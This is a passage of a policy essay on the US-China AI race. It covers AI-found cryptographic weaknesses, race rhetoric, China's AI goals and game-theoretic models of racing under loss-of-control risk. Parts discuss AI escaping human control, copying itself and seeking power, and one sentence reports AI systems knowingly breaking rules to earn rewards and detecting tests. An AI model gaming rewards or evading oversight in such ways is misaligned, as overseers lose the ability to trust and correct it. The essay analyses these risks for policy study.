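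The lead in hacking may also not last long enough to use. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that a specialized OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, performed about as well as Mythos in outside tests. Epoch AI thinks the final version of Mythos was well ahead of the standard GPT-5.5. According to Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, had concluded by June that nobody could still keep such abilities out of the wrong hands.

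Defenders also benefited, because Anthropic gave them early access so they could fix software flaws that attackers could otherwise use. A government that kept such a model secret would not give its rivals that chance, so the public record may understate how useful a secret lead could be.

### The cryptography findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they already existed, but no one had publicly reported them. The companies have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum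 computers.

This may matter more than Mythos to the debate about decisive advantage. Many cyberattacks exploit mistakes in particular programs, which their owners can fix one at a time. A weakness in widely used mathematics could affect many systems at once, so it is closer to the shared flaw that could upset calculations about a disarming strike. If only one government could break its rival's encryption, it might be able to read military orders or even forge them.

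The announcement does not show that any government can do this. No public evidence links the weaknesses to nuclear command systems, and those systems can also use older methods. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. If such a code is truly random, as long as the message, and never reused, no computer, however powerful, can break it.

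Two competing companies also made similar discoveries within months of each other, so the first country to find such a weakness could not count on being the only one for long. Both companies reported their findings to the US government and now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, a change they had expected to take several years. Fearon's argument depends on this kind of response.

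But the response also takes time, and other organizations may move more slowly. The new methods could also have flaws. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no systems in use were at risk. According to a *New York Times* report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, which suggests that American officials fear further discoveries.

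Even a large advantage in codebreaking may not be decisive. Britain read many of Germany's secret messages during the Second World War, but the war still lasted almost six years, even though Germany had no nuclear weapons.

### Threats that are hard to imagine

Fearon asked how anyone could usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have struggled to imagine viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They add that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

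This is a good reason not to call a disarming strike impossible, and the cryptography findings strengthen it, because AI found weaknesses in mathematics that specialists had trusted. But the gorilla comparison gives no reason to think a disarming strike is likely. Besides pointing to the limits of human imagination, Fearon argues that an attacker would lack essential information and could never test its plan, and greater intelligence does not obviously solve either problem. His evidence supports the view that AI is unlikely to undo the nuclear revolution, but his conclusion that it "will not" is too confident.

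Rendall and colleagues also reply that, even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders who wrongly fear a disarming strike might be quick to use their weapons in a crisis. Before the First World War, many Europeans believed that railways and fast-firing artillery gave the attacker a decisive advantage. AI Frontiers notes that this belief helped hurry them into a war in which those technologies favored the defense, and describes a similar belief about AI today.

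Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a disarming strike in peacetime, but accepts that mutual fear could be dangerous in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues do not claim that preventive war is likely, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. The risk would be much greater if one country's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

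If Fearon's argument is correct, spreading it would make war less likely, because a government that believes its submarines and mobile missiles would survive an attack has less reason to shoot first. An American president's proclamation that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" may make China's leaders harder to convince.

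## Whether talk of a race creates one, and whether China is racing

Some critics think slogans like this one do worse than make diplomacy harder. They argue that talk of a race can create the race it describes, in four steps:

1. Leaders in one country announce that they are racing a rival and must win.
2. The rival's leaders take the announcement as a sign of hostile intent.
3. They invest more in the technology to protect themselves.
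4. The first country's leaders cite this investment as proof that the race was real, and speed up.

The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, illustrated it with a bank run. A sound bank can fail if enough of its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Each customer acts sensibly given what the others are doing, and afterwards the bank's failure seems to confirm the rumor. The argument that talk of an AI race can create one has the same structure. It holds that a rival's words are enough to start a race, whereas in an ordinary security dilemma a state responds to what its rival does.

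### From a warning to a "fiction"

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, separated the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They worried that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. But they also said the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy. They wrote the paper in November 2017, four months after China published its national AI plan.

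Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, later went much further. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book, he argues that the US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. He writes, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He finds the stronger versions of the story almost exclusively in the West. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but between companies, most of them American. He considers the fiction dangerous partly because it could become real.

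The critics' claim that the race is a fiction is in tension with their claim that talk of a race can create one. If such talk has been pushing both countries to speed up since 2017, they may be in a real race by now. The critics would then be right about how the race started but wrong that it is still a fiction.

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a Cambridge essay collection, avoids this problem by putting less weight on whether the framing is accurate. It challenges the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, led the project, and the contributors include the strategist Lawrence Freedman and a former Japanese foreign minister, Taro Kono. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the framing is powerful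 mainly because it can become self-fulfilling. It narrows the choices politicians believe they have, and it could damage the values the competition is supposed to protect. If they are right, proving that military budgets fail Wallace's test would not be enough, because an inaccurate label can still change what governments do.

### Racing against nobody

Governments have sped up to beat rivals who were not racing. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two cases in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

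In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. They feared it could use this "missile gap" to blackmail other countries or destroy American forces in a surprise attack, so they pressed for a crash program of American missiles. In 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap existed, but their dissent had little effect, and the government kept the true figures secret for years. Belfield and Ruhl think the crash program hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

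The other case is the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard and many other scientists supported an American bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. But Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942, after his advisers said a bomb would take three or four years. The Manhattan Project went on to use 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. Several of its scientists later concluded that wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The project tested the first bomb despite a small concern that it might ignite the atmosphere.

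Belfield and Ruhl think it was reasonable for the scientists to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little was known about the German program. They advise gathering better intelligence and being suspicious of alarming claims, including warnings in Washington about an "AI gap" with China. They wrote in 2022, when the United States and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips and more than 85% of Chinese PhD students in America planned to stay after graduating. Allison and Schmidt's forecast that China would pull ahead now looks like a similar mistake.

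These cases are good evidence that governments overestimate their rivals and build more than they need. They are weaker evidence that talk of a race creates one, because that also requires the rival to respond to the talk. Americans said Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb, but that did not make Germany start. The American bomb did lead to a race with the Soviet Union, but Stalin was responding to an actual weapon. In the missile case, some of the misleading talk came from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Progress in AI may be even easier to exaggerate. Belfield and Ruhl cite a warning from Missy Cummings, an AI expert, that a country could fake advances and other countries might then waste fortunes trying to copy them.

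Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. The first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, came almost four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in 2025. The history is a reason to check claims about a rival carefully, but not to assume that the rival is always weaker than it looks.

### Companies and the China argument

An overestimate is more likely to last if somebody benefits from it. "When the Chips Are Down", a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. Much of the evidence is in a companion article in Transformer, which uses newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and testimony to Congress from 2017 onward to compare what companies said about China with the policies and contracts they wanted.

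Mark Zuckerberg gave an early example in 2018, when he warned the Senate that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. The Senate had called him to testify after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his call for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. The fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

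People have used the argument for quite different purposes. According to *Against racing to AGI*, OpenAI said that restricting the use of copyrighted material would harm America's chances against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing at which a Republican and a Democrat both spoke of beating China, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it is an open secret that attaching the word "China" to a proposal is how to get things done in Washington.

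In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the research group AI Now Institute similarly calls the arms race framing a critical asset for American AI companies, because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps others. He and Heeks, who reviewed academic and policy writing on the "AI cold war", found critics arguing that this framing exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology companies and defense contractors.

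This evidence shows that companies promoted the framing and that some profited from it, but not that they invented it or that it would have faded without them. American fears took hold in 2017, after the Chinese government published its own plan. A collection of quotations also cannot show how often companies made the argument, though CSET's count of articles suggests they made it more than most.

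Many officials probably believed what they were saying. Advisers to President Biden told Axios in private that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning. Companies also used the race framing to seek different policies. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips, which cost chip companies sales, while others asked for fewer rules at home. Biden's administration mainly took the first kind of advice and Trump's has leaned toward the second, so the framing is hard to explain as one industry's lobbying line.

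Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two research organizations that the article says influenced Biden's policies. If anything, this makes the article more credible, because it criticizes people close to Transformer's own funder.

### One chip, four readings

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, looked at both countries at once. They compared four bodies of text from the months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025: American government documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and posts on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened so that it could sell it in China under American export rules. Each group of writers saw something different in it:

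| Source | What the chip mainly meant |
|---|---|
| American government | A chokepoint that was leaking |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that had failed |
| Reddit | The price of Nvidia's shares |
| Zhihu | China's continuing dependence on Nvidia's software |

American officials and Chinese state media drew opposite conclusions from the same facts, and both conclusions favored more competition. A House committee wanted to know whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet said sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate for themselves. Liu and Widder describe this as a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, and people then cite the effects as proof of the race.

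The loop can also run inside one country without a response from the rival. Before R1, the belief that AI needs ever more computing power led investors to pay for data centers, and the data centers then seemed to confirm it. R1 needed so little hardware that it was evidence against this belief, but Liu and Widder found that American officials took it as another reason to build faster.

Their method is good at showing how people interpreted an event, but it cannot show that those interpretations caused anyone to spend money. The study also covers only one company's model over a short period. The Reddit and Zhihu users in this case are mostly technology enthusiasts, so their posts are a poor guide to public opinion. Articles on Xinhuanet show what China's government wants people to read, which may not be what its leaders think.

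One of the findings also counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency that runs the site, celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that put China in the lead and left America following. This is race language, though milder than a call to win global dominance.

### Chips as the best example

The contest over chips fits the four steps better than anything else in AI. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American policymakers worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general, then came to focus on China. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

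In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee, the Brookings scholar Kyle Chan (2026) calls China's response to the export controls a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese companies had almost 41% of it, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run.

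Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls could lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

This is strong evidence that each country's steps provoke the other, but weaker evidence that talk of a race does, because China was responding to sanctions. A government that cannot buy chips has a good reason to make them, whether or not anyone talks of a race. China also wanted its own chip industry long before Americans began to talk about an AI race. It founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 it set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. The talk mattered only if the United States would have imposed weaker controls, or none, without it. That is plausible, but a government could also decide to keep advanced chips from a rival's military without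 believing in any race.

### What China's government wants from AI

The argument that talk of a race is self-fulfilling would matter much less if China were already racing to superintelligence for its own reasons. Chan told the committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers and that they want to use AI to improve the rest of the economy. Through its "AI Plus" program, the government aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and public services. Chan says Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole are racing instead to make models cheaper, get more people to use them and put AI into robots, cars and other machines.

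Spending fits this account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and in April 2026 the four biggest American cloud companies were planning to spend $650 billion that year. However, export controls limit how many good chips Chinese companies can buy, so they may be spending less partly because they can't get more chips.

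Chinese AI also lacks most of the secrecy of a weapons program. Many leading companies release open-weight models and publish detailed technical reports on how they built them. But there are some signs of more caution. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States.

A secret program could exist alongside the public one, and its absence from public documents would prove little. But it would need a lot of electricity and a great many advanced chips, the resource China is shortest of. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that American intelligence could watch for such a program by tracking how much power data centers draw from the grid.

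### Reasons to think China is racing

Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but do not yet think much about superintelligence.

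These aims may matter even if the Chinese government does not share them. American companies set out to build AGI years before officials in Washington took much interest. If a Chinese company came close to building it, China would be in the race whether or not Beijing had decided to enter. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that the most intense competition is between American companies, but with China's best models only months behind, it is becoming harder to leave Chinese companies out.

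Some people in China already want to go faster. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers that worry Americans, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). He said Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks".

China's armed forces are certainly competing. Chan says military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defense. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in a Chinese government magazine that American models such as Mythos could make cyberattacks much cheaper and easier. According to Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, a Swedish report on the article, Chen called AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new track of great-power rivalry. But this is evidence of a military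 and technological contest, which China could pursue without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

The same is true of China's efforts to get American chips and models. A company that wants to sell chatbots or design factory robots has as much reason to want the chips as one that wants superintelligence. Besides distillation, Chan lists chip smuggling and the use of computers in other countries among the ways Chinese developers have kept up. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation describes a smuggling network, shut down in January 2026, that relabeled Nvidia chips with the name of an invented company before sending them toward China. Two months later, American prosecutors charged three people over an order for about 750 servers containing nearly $170 million worth of restricted chips. That is about 1% of what Alibaba alone plans to invest each year, though prosecutors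 presumably miss many shipments.

### The *Qiushi* essay

It is no longer so clear that China's leaders dismiss the idea of superintelligence, which was long an easy reason to say they were not racing to build it. NDTV's *Explained* traces official concern to a safety framework of September 2024, which said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and seek power. A revised version in 2025 added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence. The third version, published in September 2026, warns that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" that could take it beyond human control, according to The Korea Times.

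In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject yet in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs points out that the essay may express only the journal's own view and does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also interpret the essay's term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

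The essay can support either side, because a government that believes in an intelligence explosion has a reason to avoid one but also a reason to fear that America will get there first. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would race once its leaders grasped the importance of AGI. If *Qiushi* reflects their views, they are at least beginning to grasp it, and their first published reaction is alarm.

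Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. The public evidence supports their judgment about China. China is competing hard in AI and trying to replace American chips as quickly as it can, but nothing published yet shows that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

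### How Beijing talks about the race

Chinese officials and state media usually reject the race label in public. Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who blame Washington's "winner-takes-all" thinking for pushing safety aside. China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations has urged governments to be careful with military AI to avoid an arms race.

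The state magazine *Beijing Review* has even published a version of the self-fulfilling argument, Edemilson Paraná's essay *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). Paraná argues that if each side expects the other to exploit any restraint, both will see speeding up as rational. American restrictions then encourage Chinese self-reliance, and Chinese progress encourages more restrictions. Unlike proponents of the "fiction" version, Paraná accepts that the technological rivalry is real.

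Beijing has its own reason to dislike the "race" label, since Americans use it to justify keeping chips out of China. Chinese officials and state media have also criticized proposals to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, but only to the extent that American companies could keep their lead over China. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that *China Daily* called this and similar appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, while *Global Times* saw a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition".

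This reaction is some of the best evidence for the second step of the self-fulfilling argument. Chinese officials read hostile intent into an American call for caution, and they had some reason to, because the proposal explicitly included keeping China behind.

The message also seems to depend on the audience. *Global Times*, *China Daily* and *Beijing Review* publish in English, largely for foreigners, while Chen Yixin was writing for a Chinese regulator's magazine and Xinhua's celebration of R1 was in Chinese. These articles are too few to prove that Beijing says one thing abroad and another at home, but they are a reason not to treat its rejection of the label as proof that it is not competing.

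### Rivalry under another name

The obvious objection is that America and China would be rivals even if nobody talked about a race. They disagree about Taiwan, their armed forces plan for war with each other, and each would like to depend less on the other's technology. Many critics accept this. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says that the competition and the risks are real, but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage.

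The objection defeats the claim that talk created the rivalry. It does not defeat the more modest claim that talk affects the form the rivalry takes. Two countries that distrust each other could compete mainly to put AI into factories, or mainly to build superintelligence first, and what their leaders say might influence which of these they choose. The dispute is hard to settle because the loudest talk tends to come when the underlying interests are also strongest. Some kinds of evidence could still help to separate them:

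| Evidence | If words drive the competition | If interests drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | China speeds up after American speeches, even when policy stays the same | China speeds up after new sanctions or new American abilities |
| Internal records | Chinese officials cite American declarations when they ask for money | They cite chip shortages, Taiwan or military needs |
| Other technologies | Competition is fiercest where leaders talk of a race | It is just as fierce where nobody does |
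| A change of language | Competition eases when one side drops the race framing | It carries on as before |

The timing, which is only partly known, suggests that US talk of a race was not enough to turn China toward AGI. In November 2024 a US government commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, and in July 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. In August 2025 China's government published detailed plans for AI Plus, which is mostly about using AI, and by the following April Chan saw no sign that Chinese policymakers had made AGI their goal. China's big push on chips, by contrast, followed the export controls.

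So far, sanctions seem to have influenced China more than speeches have. But the speeches may have helped bring about the sanctions, and their effect on China may not have appeared yet, because governments can take years to change direction. The *Qiushi* essay came out sixteen months after the White House plan.

Internal records would be better evidence, but the Chinese Communist Party's archives are unlikely to open soon. Even in the United States, the public waited years to learn that the Soviet Union had only four missiles. A quicker test would be for a government to change its language without changing its export controls or military plans. But leaders usually soften their words and their policies together, so nobody can tell which change the other side responded to.

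## Whether the winner of a race would be better off

Some critics think that even if the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and one of them can win, the winner might regret it. Nobody yet knows how to reliably control a system far more capable than people, so the country that builds one first could lose control of it, and then both countries would lose. Like the gains from trade, such a shared loss would mean the contest is not zero-sum.

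This argument comes mostly from people who work on AI safety. Katja Grace surveys AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, which studies the risks of AI, wrote *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) with Gideon Futerman of Oxford. Matthew Rendall studies international relations, but his co-authors, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, are philosophers. Security scholars more often worry about a war during the race, and James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. But some security scholars also doubt that winning should be the goal. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whoever gets to AGI first.

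### Wooden horses

In an ordinary arms race, both sides spend heavily and neither gains, but a side that stops loses. Grace argued in a 2023 article for TIME that AI is different because "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared it to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person thinks another, Bob, might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first because Bob would be clumsier.

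In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that people can race without a good reason to, in response to the objection that AI companies say they are racing and behave as if they are. She imagines several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so the fact that other cities are pulling them in isn't enough reason to do the same.

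Grace thinks this matters because people use the race to justify taking risks with other people's lives and not trying to negotiate with competitors, whom they assume nothing could stop. Both excuses hold only if going fast is in each competitor's interest.

Her image does not show that the horses are full of soldiers, and she doesn't claim that it does. The image also leaves out part of what worries governments. If a neighboring city's horse contains treasure, the neighbor may use the treasure to hire an army. So a city has to weigh the danger of its own horse against the danger of being the only city without one.

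### What the case for racing assumes

Katzke and Futerman grant the main assumptions behind a race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack American data centers rather than end up at America's mercy. America would escape this danger if China had not noticed how important superintelligence was, but then there would be no race to win. America could try to keep the project secret, but data centers on that scale are hard to hide. Or China might hold off attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time for safety.

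An AI that could overpower every army could also overpower the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a lead would probably be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene. Such rapid progress would leave the least time to work out how to control the AI. Even if the AI obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

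Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: being overtaken, war and loss of control. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. A race might also lead governments to automate even nuclear launches, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Racing makes loss of control more likely because it encourages secrecy and, since an unsafe AI is quicker to build than a safe one, diverts time and money from safety research. Some AI systems have already knowingly broken rules to earn rewards, and the leading models can often tell when someone is testing them.

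Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument does not apply to racing for a moderate economic or military lead. They also take no position on how likely a loss of control is. But their conclusion depends on the danger being large enough to outweigh the temptation to win, and a simple game-theoretic model can show how large it must be.

### A game with a shared disaster

In an illustrative example, two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both held back.

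Now suppose that if either country races, a disaster leaves both at −10 with probability *p*. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p*, which falls below 3 once *p* exceeds about 13%. The table shows one country's average payoff.

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
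| 10% | 3 | 3.5 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | −1.2 | −2 |
| 20% with one racer, 30% with two | 3 | 2 | −2.3 | −2 |

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma at 10%, but at 20% it has become Jervis's Stag Hunt. A country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too, because its payoff is 3 instead of 2. If it expects the rival to race, it should race, because its payoff is −1.2 instead of −2. The rival has already created the danger, so the country may as well compete for the prize. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust.

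In the last row, a second racer makes the disaster more likely. Holding back is now best even if the rival races, so neither country needs to trust the other. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that almost no one eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because doing so is in hardly anyone's interest. But with these payoffs, the result holds only if the second racer raises the chance of disaster from 20% to more than 27%.

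### How much trust is enough

Katzke and Futerman argue that even inspections that are far from perfect could prevent a race, because a country needs only enough confidence that its rival is holding back. The game supports this up to a point. If the chance of disaster is 20%, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. The confidence required falls to 22% if the chance of disaster is 30%, but rises to 77% if it is 15%, just past the threshold.

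However, these figures assume that being left behind is only disappointing. If it is as bad as the disaster itself, so that a country gets −10 instead of 0 when only its rival races, the confidence required at 20% rises from 44% to 90%. Katzke and Futerman also treat the two outcomes as equally bad in one of their examples. America thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. Waiting would be the better choice only if the chance of China building one fell below 10%.

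Hunter Ash, who rejects most worries about AI safety, made a similar objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but those who fear superintelligence see building it as equivalent to firing it. A country that held back could not retaliate if its rival secretly built a superintelligence and kept it under control. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

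A philosophy teacher's 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that this figure is too high. If doom is as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable when the chance of doom reaches 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, but it does affect how much trust a country needs, so Ash's worry about a secret project is still an argument for very good inspections.

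A commenter on the post questioned whether the harm of doom would far outweigh the benefit of winning. Someone who expects friendly superintelligence to cure aging may think it would let them live more or less forever, and so accept a large risk to get it soon.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, an economist, an information scientist and a mathematician at RAND, reached a less hopeful result than the title of the post in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In their model, two countries choose between careful development and a faster approach that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents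 the harm from misuse, war or loss of control.

Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and lowers it by *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and a coordination game if it is smaller, in which case it is stable for both countries to be careful or for both to accelerate. For example, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating an accelerating one, the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. With these values, despite the report's title, Abraham and colleagues' game is a prisoner's dilemma only when *c* is below 1.6.

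The model's results depend mostly on two assumptions. One is that *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, a country cannot reduce the danger by staying careful, so it does better by accelerating too. Both countries accelerating is therefore a stable outcome in every version of the basic game, however great the risk. If a second accelerating country added more than 1.6 to *c* in the example, each country would do best to stay careful whatever its rival did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such a change would alter the countries' strategies.

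The other assumption is that one of the countries is certain to build AGI, so holding back only means going slower, and somebody still loses. This makes fear of losing matter more. If second place meant conquest and was worth −10, the gain from accelerating would rise from 1.6 to 4, and the danger would have to be that much greater to make mutual care stable. In the philosophy teacher's version, nobody builds superintelligence if both sides hold back, so nobody has to lose.

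Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI still seems far off. Suppose accelerating brings a net gain of 1, and countries must stick with their first choice. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, careful development has to yield only about 0.11 more per year than accelerating to keep both countries careful. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 1 more. Two countries on the verge of AGI would therefore find it hardest to trust each other. It is doubtful that careful development yields more in the meantime, given how much money companies now make from releasing new models quickly.

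In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma that leads both countries to sabotage each other. Adding decisive new weapons or the chance of a preemptive strike makes things worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

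### A leader and a laggard

All these games treat the two countries as equals, but America is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a lead. It assumes that winning by racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a country that pauses to make its AI safe can still win later without that risk.

In a winner-take-all race between two evenly matched countries, with little uncertainty about the technology, both countries race under the formulas if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning. Both pause if the harm is more than about 8.9 times the benefit. Between those values, whether they race or pause depends on trust.

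A large lead changes this. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both countries followed the same policy. The leader can now risk pausing. But the laggard still races unless catastrophe is almost four times as bad as winning is good, because racing raises its chance of victory from 5% to 19%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

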